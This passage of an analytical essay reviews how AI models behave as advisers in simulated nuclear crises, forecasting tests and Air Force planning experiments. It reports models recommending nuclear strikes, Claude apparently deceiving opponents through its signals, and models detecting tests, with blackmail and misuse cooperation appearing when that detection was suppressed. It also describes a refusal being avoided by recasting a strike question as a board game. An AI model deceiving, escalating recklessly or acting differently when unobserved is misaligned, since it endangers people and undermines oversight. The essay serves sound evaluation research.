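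Changing the country made a large difference to the advice. Averaged over the eight models, the nuclear-option rate was 31% when North Korea was making the decision, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The rest of the scenario was identical, so this could be a failed invariance test, but it could also reflect real differences in arsenals and doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues accept that some of the differences may be strategically appropriate and that their design can't show which. A staff could narrow the question by stating the arsenal and doctrine in the brief and keeping them fixed while changing the country's name. Any remaining difference would be harder to defend, though a model might reasonably treat the brief as implausible if it gave a country another country's doctrine.

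The effect of the added sentences is hard to interpret for a similar reason. One described the situation as a threat to the country's survival, and the other raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together they increased the nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. A threat to survival could justify stronger advice, but the mere suggestion of a strike does not. Jensen and colleagues never tested the survival sentence alone, so the increase could reflect good judgement, suggestibility or both.

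The list of options also shaped the answers. In a smaller check, the team added "None of the above" and asked what the model would recommend instead. Models chose it in 12 of 64 responses on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 arms control responses proposed conditional cooperation, but the original options were only to cooperate or refuse. A staff that offers only "reinforce" and "wait" might likewise never learn that the system would recommend keeping the neighbour talking until the storms arrive.

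The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether a model that threatens nuclear force in 20% of cases does so too often. Five experts might also have disagreed. But an expert who answered the same question differently within an hour would have to explain what had changed her mind, and the models' answers varied even though the brief stayed the same.

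### The same crisis in another language

Accurately translating a brief should not change the advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested this with nine models and prompts in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised Alpha, one of two invented countries competing for a resource, in the last round of their contest. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win at once without retaliation. In different versions of the scenario, Alpha was losing badly, level or already winning. The table shows how often four of the models launched in English and Japanese, with 30 runs for each figure.

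| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 fails this invariance test badly. When Alpha was already winning, Claude launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run of the same situation, so English didn't always produce the most launches.

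Touchent attributes the effect mainly to the language in which the model reasons. When Alpha was winning, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs with an English prompt and an instruction to reason in English, and in 37% with the same prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about reasoning, the English prompt led to launches in 40% of runs. The instruction to reason in English therefore more than doubled the launch rate, although an English-speaking staff might well consider it a harmless formality. The instruction to reason in Japanese barely changed the rate. The experiment shows that the choice of language matters once the model is told which one to reason in, but not that telling it to reason in Japanese would make ordinary English requests safer.

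The rates are weak evidence of what these models would advise in a real crisis. Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The prompt didn't mention casualties and told the model that its leaders expected it to win, so a launch was never a mistake under the rules. Models capable of extended reasoning ran at a low reasoning setting, and a higher one might have changed their answers. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, which could account for some of the difference between languages, but not for the difference between 93% and 37%, because both of those conditions used the same English prompt.

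The written reasoning did partly predict the decision. In the 30 English runs with Alpha winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 whose reasoning contained words such as "civilians" or "disproportionate", and in 11 of the other 17. Touchent compiled the word list after reading the models' reasoning, so the pattern needs confirming on new runs.

GPT-5.2 did much better on the language test, launching in at least 93% of runs in every language. But it was about as likely to launch when Alpha was far ahead as when Alpha was losing. If an unnecessary nuclear strike is worse than a necessary one, this fails the counterfactual test. It isn't an error under the rules of the game, though, because they set no penalty for destroying the other country. Whether GPT-5.2 failed therefore depends on which aims it should have had as an adviser, and the prompt gave it only one.

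### Checks for systems better than their judges

A staff can run a counterfactual test only if it knows how the answer should change. That is harder to know if the system is a better strategist than anyone on the staff. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) offers a partial solution. Even when nobody knows the right answers to a set of questions, logic may require the answers to be consistent with each other. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, although the check can't identify which.

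Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, scores positions consistently. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change either player's chances. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, its score changed by more than 0.5 when the board was rotated or reflected. In a position from a master-level game, it put Black's chance of winning at 68%, but at 0% after Black made the move Leela had recommended. A beginner could recognise these faults without being able to find the right move.

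Faults like these are rare in a strong system, and ordinary testing may miss them. A search that adjusted positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many of the larger contradictions as random sampling did. Making Leela stronger by letting it examine eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, but did not eliminate them.

Forecasts in words were much less consistent. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the chance of an event and, separately, the chance that it wouldn't happen, the two answers missed a total of 100% by more than 20 percentage points in 11% of cases. Rewording a question moved the forecast by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. Telling the model to start by considering the opposite question cut the first kind of failure to 3%, but the second rose slightly, to 17%. These rates are out of date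 because GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models, but it is probably still true that fixing one inconsistency may leave others in place.

The island staff could use similar rules. Suppose the system estimates a 15% chance of a landing if no garrison is sent. Asked separately, it gives 35% if the trade talks fail and 30% if they succeed. The overall figure must lie between 30% and 35%, so the estimates are inconsistent. This affects the decision, because the government should wait at 15% but send the garrison at 30% or 35%. The system has advised waiting even though its own forecasts favour a garrison whether the talks fail or succeed. The staff can find this error without knowing anything about the neighbour's plans.

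Some rules for how an answer should change are less reliable in strategy than elsewhere. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, then asked again with their criminal records made better or worse. In 78 cases, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one, which is clearly wrong. A military staff might similarly expect more loaded transports to mean a higher chance of a landing. But a neighbour that loads its transports in full view of satellites may be bluffing, so a good adviser could lower its estimate.

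Advice can also change the outcome it predicts, as when a forecast of a landing leads the government to send the troops that deter it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their current method doesn't handle such forecasts. The staff can reduce the problem by always asking for both the chance of a landing with a garrison and the chance without one.

Developers could train models to pass these checks, and Pres and colleagues argue for training them to be consistent in general. This might remove real faults, but a buyer would then learn less from a pass on the same checks. Consistency alone is also a poor target, since a model can achieve it by giving the same answer to everything. Pres and colleagues therefore combine it with training on correct answers, but these mostly don't exist for forecasts about a foreign cabinet.

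A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers may all repeat the same mistake. Gemini was by far the most consistent model in Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other, in 1.9% of responses. When asked whether to build nuclear weapons, all eight models advised against it at least 99% of the time. That may be good advice in all those scenarios, or the models may give it even when it would be wrong, and repeating the questions can't show which.

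In the island example, suppose the system has learned that garrisons deter, but this neighbour's leader would treat any garrison as a reason to land. The system could recommend the garrison in every wording, language and option order, withdraw it whenever p fell below 0.2, and give consistent probabilities. It would also reverse its advice if the brief said that a garrison would provoke him, but the brief doesn't say so because nobody on the staff knows it either. To discover the error, the staff would need evidence about the leader, such as how he responded the last time someone sent troops to a place he claimed.

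## How have AI systems behaved in simulated crises?

The staff can test how a system handles an opponent by having it play against one. Suppose an officer plays the neighbour and the AI system plays the government. The system lands the garrison and predicts that the neighbour's ships will stay in port, but the officer sends them to sea. Unlike repeatedly rewording a single brief, this lets the staff see how wrong the forecast was, whether the system changes its view of the neighbour, and whether its next move fits that view.

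In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most of the models escalated suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and arms races occasionally ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Touchent quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and depended heavily on the scenario. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models also couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. That would be a serious weakness on the island, where the advice depends on how one particular leader reacts to a garrison. But the models in both studies are long out of date.

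### Payne's tournament

In his own study, published in February 2026, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, the model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own abilities. It then forecast the opponent's next move and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time.

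The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a score that the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Returning to the start line scored 0, and a limited nuclear strike scored 450. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made them more aggressive. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

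Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. Claude reached a score of at least 450 in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne describes this as using tactical nuclear weapons, but some of these games may have involved only threats, because a threat to destroy cities scores 850, higher than a strike on a military target. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice.

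### Forecasts and signals

The models predicted each other fairly well, on Payne's figures:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of forecasts, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Own actions within 50 points of the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
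| Own actions at least 50 points above the signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |

GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated them by 55. Claude's errors almost cancelled out.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because 11 of the 30 options score between 3 and 100. If a model forecasts sanctions (30) and the opponent starts a ground advance with sustained bombardment (70), the forecast still counts as within 50 points. Payne also doesn't report how well a simple method would have done, such as predicting that the opponent would repeat its last move. In one game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns, so that method would probably have worked well there.

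Some of the mistakes came at decisive moments. In one game, Claude was close to winning with two turns left. It noted that GPT-5.2 hadn't followed through on a nuclear threat, and took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

Payne argues that Claude used its signals to deceive, building trust at low stakes and exploiting it at high ones. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when they scored below 200 for aggressiveness, but 60% of its actions above 500 went further than it had signaled. However, Payne sorted the turns by how aggressive the action was, which would produce some of this pattern by itself. Even if a player's actions varied randomly around its signals, its most aggressive actions would mostly exceed its signals.

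Accidents also make some moves look deceptive. At the end of Payne's main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, the model signaled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised its action to 1,000. It is also unclear how a signal could mislead anyone about the current turn. In one passage of the appendices, signals are a way to communicate within a turn, but in another, neither side sees the other's signal until both have acted. If the second passage is right, a false signal could affect only the player's later reputation.

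### Self-assessment

The models often wrote perceptively about their own limits. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could judge its uncertainty but that this hadn't improved its predictions, and Payne considers that accurate. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risk of further escalation, then escalated to threatening cities in the same turn.

Such remarks don't show that a model knows how good its forecasts are, because anyone forecasting a nuclear crisis can safely admit uncertainty. If a model's confidence is informative, its high-confidence forecasts should be more accurate than its low-confidence ones. Payne recorded the models' confidence and self-ratings but doesn't report comparing them with the models' forecasting errors. He has put the full results online, so other researchers could make the comparison.

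The models had to write their forecasts before acting, and Payne also suggests that their reasoning therefore informed their actions. But a model can write a forecast and then act without relying on it, just as it can write a chain of thought that doesn't affect its answer.

### The reversal under deadlines

In Payne's most striking result, the balance between Claude and GPT-5.2 reversed in scenarios with a deadline. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

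| Model | Wins without a scenario deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2's median highest score per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne suggests that training had made the model less likely to escalate, but that certain defeat could override this effect. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

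The number of games is small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, the chance of all six being in deadline games would be about 3%. The same calculation for Claude's four losses gives 3%, but the two results aren't independent, because three of those losses were to GPT-5.2.

The deadline may not have been the cause either, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, an enemy nuclear attack was imminent and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the model's government faced overthrow and the model was told to consider all options. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. His best evidence that the deadline mattered is a contest over mineral deposits, where the prompt didn't mention nuclear weapons but the side with more territory after 15 turns would win everything. GPT-5.2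 won both of its games in this scenario. In one, it was behind on the last turn and ordered a limited nuclear strike because it would otherwise certainly lose.

Researchers could settle this by running the same scenario with and without a deadline. The island staff should do the same, because its brief contains a natural deadline, the autumn storms. A system that recommends patience when the brief omits the storms might recommend a strike if told they are three weeks away.

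### No concessions

No model chose any of the eight options that gave something up, from a symbolic concession to surrender. Their mildest action, returning to the start line, made up 6.9% of their choices. When they de-escalated, they used less force but never accommodated the opponent or withdrew from their positions. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may have made the models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

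The rules offer a simpler explanation. Territory decided the winner, and a player that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory. The scenarios also described failure as disastrous, often with allies defecting or rivals attacking if the player backed down. The list of options included withdrawals and a proposed ceasefire, but no bargain in which both sides gave something up. Models can suggest compromises when the format allows it, as some did on arms control in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark.

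GPT-5.2's behaviour in games without deadlines only partly fits this explanation. It never made a concession, but it kept losing ground rather than escalate, so it wasn't simply doing whatever would win. Researchers could test this by changing the rules so that a negotiated withdrawal earned more than a victory after a nuclear strike. If the models still never conceded, the rules would no longer explain why.

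The same rules also make deterrence look weak. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, but the game gave them little reason to back down. If a staff had a model play the neighbour a thousand times, they would learn how often that model backs down under their rules. The neighbour's real cabinet could back down much more or less often.

### Theory of mind or imitation?

In 2021, Payne thought strategy was hard for machines because it takes imagination and empathy. He now credits the models with theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and intend) and metacognition (the ability to assess one's own thinking).

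Simulated crises have produced some good evidence for theory of mind in AI systems. Claude noticed that GPT-5.2 kept doing less than it had signalled, and in another game it distinguished an opponent's dishonest signals from its real determination to hold territory. After Claude had an accident, it noted that the opponent didn't know it was an accident and might think it was planned. Psychologists test children for theory of mind in a similar way, by asking them what someone with a false belief will do.

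However, the game required much of this reasoning. Payne writes that the models produced such assessments unprompted, but in every reflection phase they had to judge the opponent's credibility, how well it predicted their moves, and how well they reasoned about their own reasoning. A model that answers these questions will use the language of theory of mind and metacognition whether or not it has either ability.

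Some of Payne's examples also repeat the briefing. He quotes GPT-5.2 describing Gemini's leadership as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. He considers that this description "emerged organically", but the intelligence assessment given to GPT-5.2 used almost the same words. Gemini's supposed strategy of seeming unpredictable has a similar source. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable in his profile, which also called his style "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated when it explained its strategy.

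Another possibility is that the models were imitating books about strategy. Their training text probably included a great deal about the Cold War, which the game closely resembled. Payne replies that each model played both states, and that the models behaved very differently despite having the same briefings. This shows that the briefings didn't determine what the models did, but it doesn't rule out imitation, since different models could imitate different parts of the same literature.

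Imitation and skill are also compatible, because a model could learn from books how to predict an opponent's moves. A government needs to know whether the model can do this with an opponent that the books don't describe. Researchers could test this with a scripted opponent that follows an odd rule, such as escalating after every offer of talks and backing down after every insult. They would leave out the leader profiles and the questions about the opponent's thinking. If the model's forecasts became accurate as the game went on, that would show it had learned how this opponent behaves. If it kept expecting offers of talks to prevent escalation, imitation would be the better explanation.

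A model could pass that test by spotting a pattern without representing what the opponent believes. Accidents allow a more specific test. The government's ships could enter the neighbour's waters by accident in one game and on purpose in another, with the neighbour seeing the same thing in both. The model should forecast the same response in both games. If it expects a milder response to the accident, it is wrongly attributing its own information to the neighbour. If researchers then let the neighbour discover that it was an accident, the forecast should change. Payne's games included 46 turns with accidents, but he didn't pair them with matching deliberate moves.

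### Comparisons with people and past wars

Payne notes that the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than leaders have historically. But those leaders were risking real cities, so comparing the models with people playing the same game would be fairer. Payne's tournament had no human players. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers, and they recommend collecting some from experts. Without such a comparison, it isn't clear how much of the models' aggression comes from the models and how much from the game.

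In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned real conflicts since 1945 into 136 anonymised scenarios and asked nine models for tactical decisions. They scored the answers on targets, resources, timing and the protection of the model's own forces. They also checked the recommendations against the laws of war, and report that those from small models designed to run on military equipment in the field broke these laws in nearly 70% of cases.

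The legal test is useful, but WARBENCH reveals little about strategy because its scenarios are deliberately limited to local engagements and no opponent responds to the model's choice. Models may also have recognised some of the battles from their training data. The researchers discarded any scenario that a model could continue from its opening words, but they could run their statistical test for memorised text only on open models. A closed model might therefore score well partly because its training data included what happened next.

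### Does the model know that it is a game?

Even a well-designed game may not show how a model would advise in a real crisis if the model detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave better than usual because its behaviour may be judged, or more recklessly because nobody will die. Payne's results could therefore understate or overstate how aggressive the same models would be in a real crisis, and he reports no measure of whether they detected that they were in a game.

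Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. It measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest. The direct question may have led models to consider whether a record was a test when they otherwise wouldn't have, and a model could also have hidden what it knew.

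Models vary a lot in how often they mention that they might be in a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also found significant evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model didn't always put into words. By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how 15 models responded to hints about preferences, and 11 of them treated the exchange as a test in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

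Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. But suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test led to a few blackmail attempts. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, described in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and little effect elsewhere. The model may spot people who want to misuse it partly by considering whether it is being tested. If so, the suppression removed a safeguard that would also work in real use.

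There is more direct evidence that calling something a game affects whether models give military advice. Several models refused to answer Touchent's nuclear question until he turned it into a board game. If a model would refuse to advise on a real strike, its moves in a game are poor evidence of what it would recommend in a real crisis.

A real crisis also reaches the model as a prompt. The model can't observe events directly, so if the real brief looks like an exercise, its advice should be the same. But real briefs may contain clues that exercises lack, such as contradictory reports, misspelt names and connections to live databases.

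A model might also mistake a real crisis for an exercise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff sends its system 1,000 exercises for every real crisis, and that 10% of exercises and 90% of real crises look real. On average, 100 exercises will look real for every 0.9 real crises that do, so a brief that looks real has less than a 1% chance of being real. A model that reasoned well would still assume it was in an exercise, and its behavior in exercises, including any recklessness, could then carry over to the real crisis.

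The staff could test this by writing two versions of the island brief that state the same facts. One would use invented country names and a heading that identifies it as an exercise, while the other would use real names and look like the staff's daily traffic. The staff would run each version 50 times and compare how often the system recommends a garrison. In separate conversations, they would ask the system whether each version was a test. If the system tells the two apart and its advice differs, its record in war games is a poor guide to what it would recommend in a real crisis. If its advice is the same but it identifies both versions as exercises, the staff still wouldn't know what it would recommend if it judged the crisis to be real. With an open model, researchers could also suppress the internal activity associated with recognizing a test and run the brief again.

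## How can people judge advice they could not have worked out themselves?

A minister who has never studied naval warfare can't redo an admiral's calculations, nor can a patient redo a surgeon's diagnosis. Both may still have good reason to trust the advice, because the adviser has usually been right. An AI system that planned better than anyone on the staff would put the whole staff in the minister's position, so it matters whether past success is enough reason to trust its advice.

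### Is a good record enough?

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors can often rely on advice they can't explain if tests show that it works. Some commentators think doctors shouldn't defer to a system that can't justify its recommendations by the principles of the field. London replies that doctors have always used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Tests on patients justified both drugs. When knowledge of causes is patchy, a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible explanation. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods.

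*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends a related view of computer simulations, which are often too long for anyone to follow step by step. The view is called computational reliabilism because it applies Goldman's reliabilism to simulations. On this view, evidence that a simulation is dependable comes from four sources: checks that the program is correct and fits the world, checks that small changes don't upset its results, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (2025) later extends the view to algorithms in general and stresses that all such evidence lies outside the algorithm, so nobody has to show how the algorithm works internally.

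On this view, a track record is only part of the case for trusting a system, though the other parts can't fully replace it. Staff can check, without waiting for a crisis, that the island system calculates the threshold correctly. But they need cases in which the neighbour acted to check whether the system's picture of the neighbour is accurate.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that the benefit of an accurate medical AI depends on what doctors and patients do with its output, and that doctors may reasonably prefer a less accurate system that they can interpret. A minister could similarly misuse an accurate forecast of a landing if she didn't know it assumed calm seas.

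Past success is a less reliable guide in strategy than in medicine. Aspirin works the same way on the next patient, but crises are rare, opponents adapt, and the conditions behind past successes can change when a new leader takes office or a new missile enters service. The Go program KataGo had an excellent record against ordinary opponents, but it lost once someone looked for a way to beat it. Medicine can also test treatments in randomized trials, whereas governments don't choose at random which islands to garrison.

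The shortage of cases is severe. Suppose human advisers are known to be right 60% of the time in a certain kind of crisis and a new system is really right 70% of the time. The usual standard for a test allows a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and requires an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of cases needed is

n = (1.96√(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84√(0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 180.

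At one comparable crisis a year, the test would take 180 years. If the human rate also had to be estimated from a separate set of cases, each side would need about 356. A huge advantage would show up much sooner, since a system that was right 90% of the time would need only about 20 cases. A record can therefore expose a very good or very bad adviser, but not a modest improvement. (There is also the reference-class problem of deciding which crises count as comparable.)

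No general has a record of 180 crises either, so a government that required such a record would have to reject its human advisers too. Governments have to judge both human and AI advisers by evidence that accumulates faster.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are one such source. The island crisis happens once, but the staff can ask the system hundreds of smaller questions, such as whether the neighbour's tankers will leave port by Friday or whether the trade talks will resume this month.

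The most common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the invented example below, three forecasters assess ten exercises, two of which end in a landing.

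| Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for all ten | (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 | 0.16 |
| 70% for three exercises, including both landings, and 10% for the rest | (2 × 0.09 + 0.49 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 | 0.074 |
| 100% for the same three and 0% for the rest | (0 + 0 + 1) / 10 | 0.10 |

The first forecaster gets the overall frequency right but can't tell a dangerous exercise from a harmless one. The third tells them apart exactly as well as the second, but scores worse because it was certain about the exercise that turned out to be harmless.

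AI forecasters have improved quickly. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built a system that searched the news before answering. It scored 0.179, where lower is better, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on prediction platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025 it reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The best models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have appeared since, so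 the gap may have closed. But many of the questions concern prices, economic statistics and other regularly published figures, which are easier to learn from than the secret decisions of one cabinet.

Testing a model on past events is faster than waiting for new ones, but a model trained on text from after a crisis may remember how it ended. Choosing events from after the end of its training helps only partly, because the answer can leak in other ways, which Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). A search engine restricted to older pages may still return pages that someone has since updated. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects only questions that have been settled. If one of them is "Will the neighbour land before 2030?", the answer must be yes, because a no would not be known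 until 2030.

Even a system with an excellent forecasting score may give bad advice. Suppose a government should send a garrison if the chance of a landing without one is above 20%, and the true chance is 25%. One forecaster says 15% and another says 60%. The first is much closer and will earn the better score over many such cases, but its forecast is below the threshold, so it wrongly advises waiting. The second forecaster is less accurate but correctly advises sending the garrison.

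Scores also cover only the choice the government made. Good advice on whether to send a garrison requires forecasting the chance of a landing both with and without one, and events can test only one of those forecasts. Past cases don't easily supply the other, because governments tend to send garrisons where they expect trouble. Garrisoned islands may therefore suffer more landings than empty ones, even if every garrison makes a landing less likely. A system that learned from that pattern could forecast landings accurately and still be wrong about what garrisons do. Forecasting also doesn't require thinking of options nobody asked about, such as prolonging the talks.

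### Experts as graders

Experts might be able to judge advice when events can't show whether it was good. The US Air Force has used experts this way in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies and a military software team each have about two weeks to build planning tools. The experiments tested different tasks and produced quite different results, so a figure from one is weak evidence about another.

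The first DASH sprint took place in April 2025. The software had to work out which actions were possible and permissible for a given object, from striking it to resupplying it. Henley (2025) reports in an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them. Decisions were seven times faster, the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were "on par with human error". Because everyone used the tools second, practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

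The second, in July 2025, required matching weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software again made errors about as often as people did. One adjustment to one supplier's program would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude was less enthusiastic in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the software's options wouldn't have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example, in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. A grader would have to know about both the weapon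 and the weather to catch that error.

The speed figures also depend on what is counted. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold advantage from options per minute. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*).

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the result most favourable to the machines. Teams wrote whole courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best system's options were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes to write theirs, and 48% met that standard.

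The conditions explain much of that gap. Ohlund described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress, with one hour to solve problems outside their normal training. Most had experience only in air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites, jamming and cyber operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents and data, because the real figures are classified. People forgot some of it under pressure, while the best software retained all of it. The company behind the best system had also reorganised every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative material so that its program could read it. People may well be hurried and face unfamiliar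 problems in a real crisis too, but the result doesn't show how the software would perform against an experienced staff with its own data.

The 97% also comes from the best of several systems, and luck raises the top score in any such group. If six systems were each truly right 80% of the time, and graders checked 30 options from each, the best would typically score just under 90%. Luck of that size can't explain the gap between 48% and 97%, but a buyer should expect the winning system to do somewhat worse next time. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

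Neither account names the graders, says whether they knew which options came from a machine, or defines "viable and tactically valid". In the second experiment, the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators, but the Department of War's account doesn't say who decided whether a recommendation was valid. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether an option counted in the 97% was a good plan or merely one that broke no rules. In the island case, landing 500 troops by Thursday may be tactically viable in every respect and still provoke the invasion it was meant to prevent.

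Two experiments in 2026 came closer to real staff work. In May, software from different companies identified objects, matched weapons to them and wrote courses of action in a single chain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that the analysis was still under way. Accuracy will matter more here because errors build up along a chain. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and a later step can't repair an earlier one, the whole chain is right only about 73% of the time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of another experiment that summer, gives no validity figures either. It quotes Ohlund on presenting people with ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Answers to such problems are much harder to grade than the choice of a weapon that can't see through cloud.

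### When the grader is another AI

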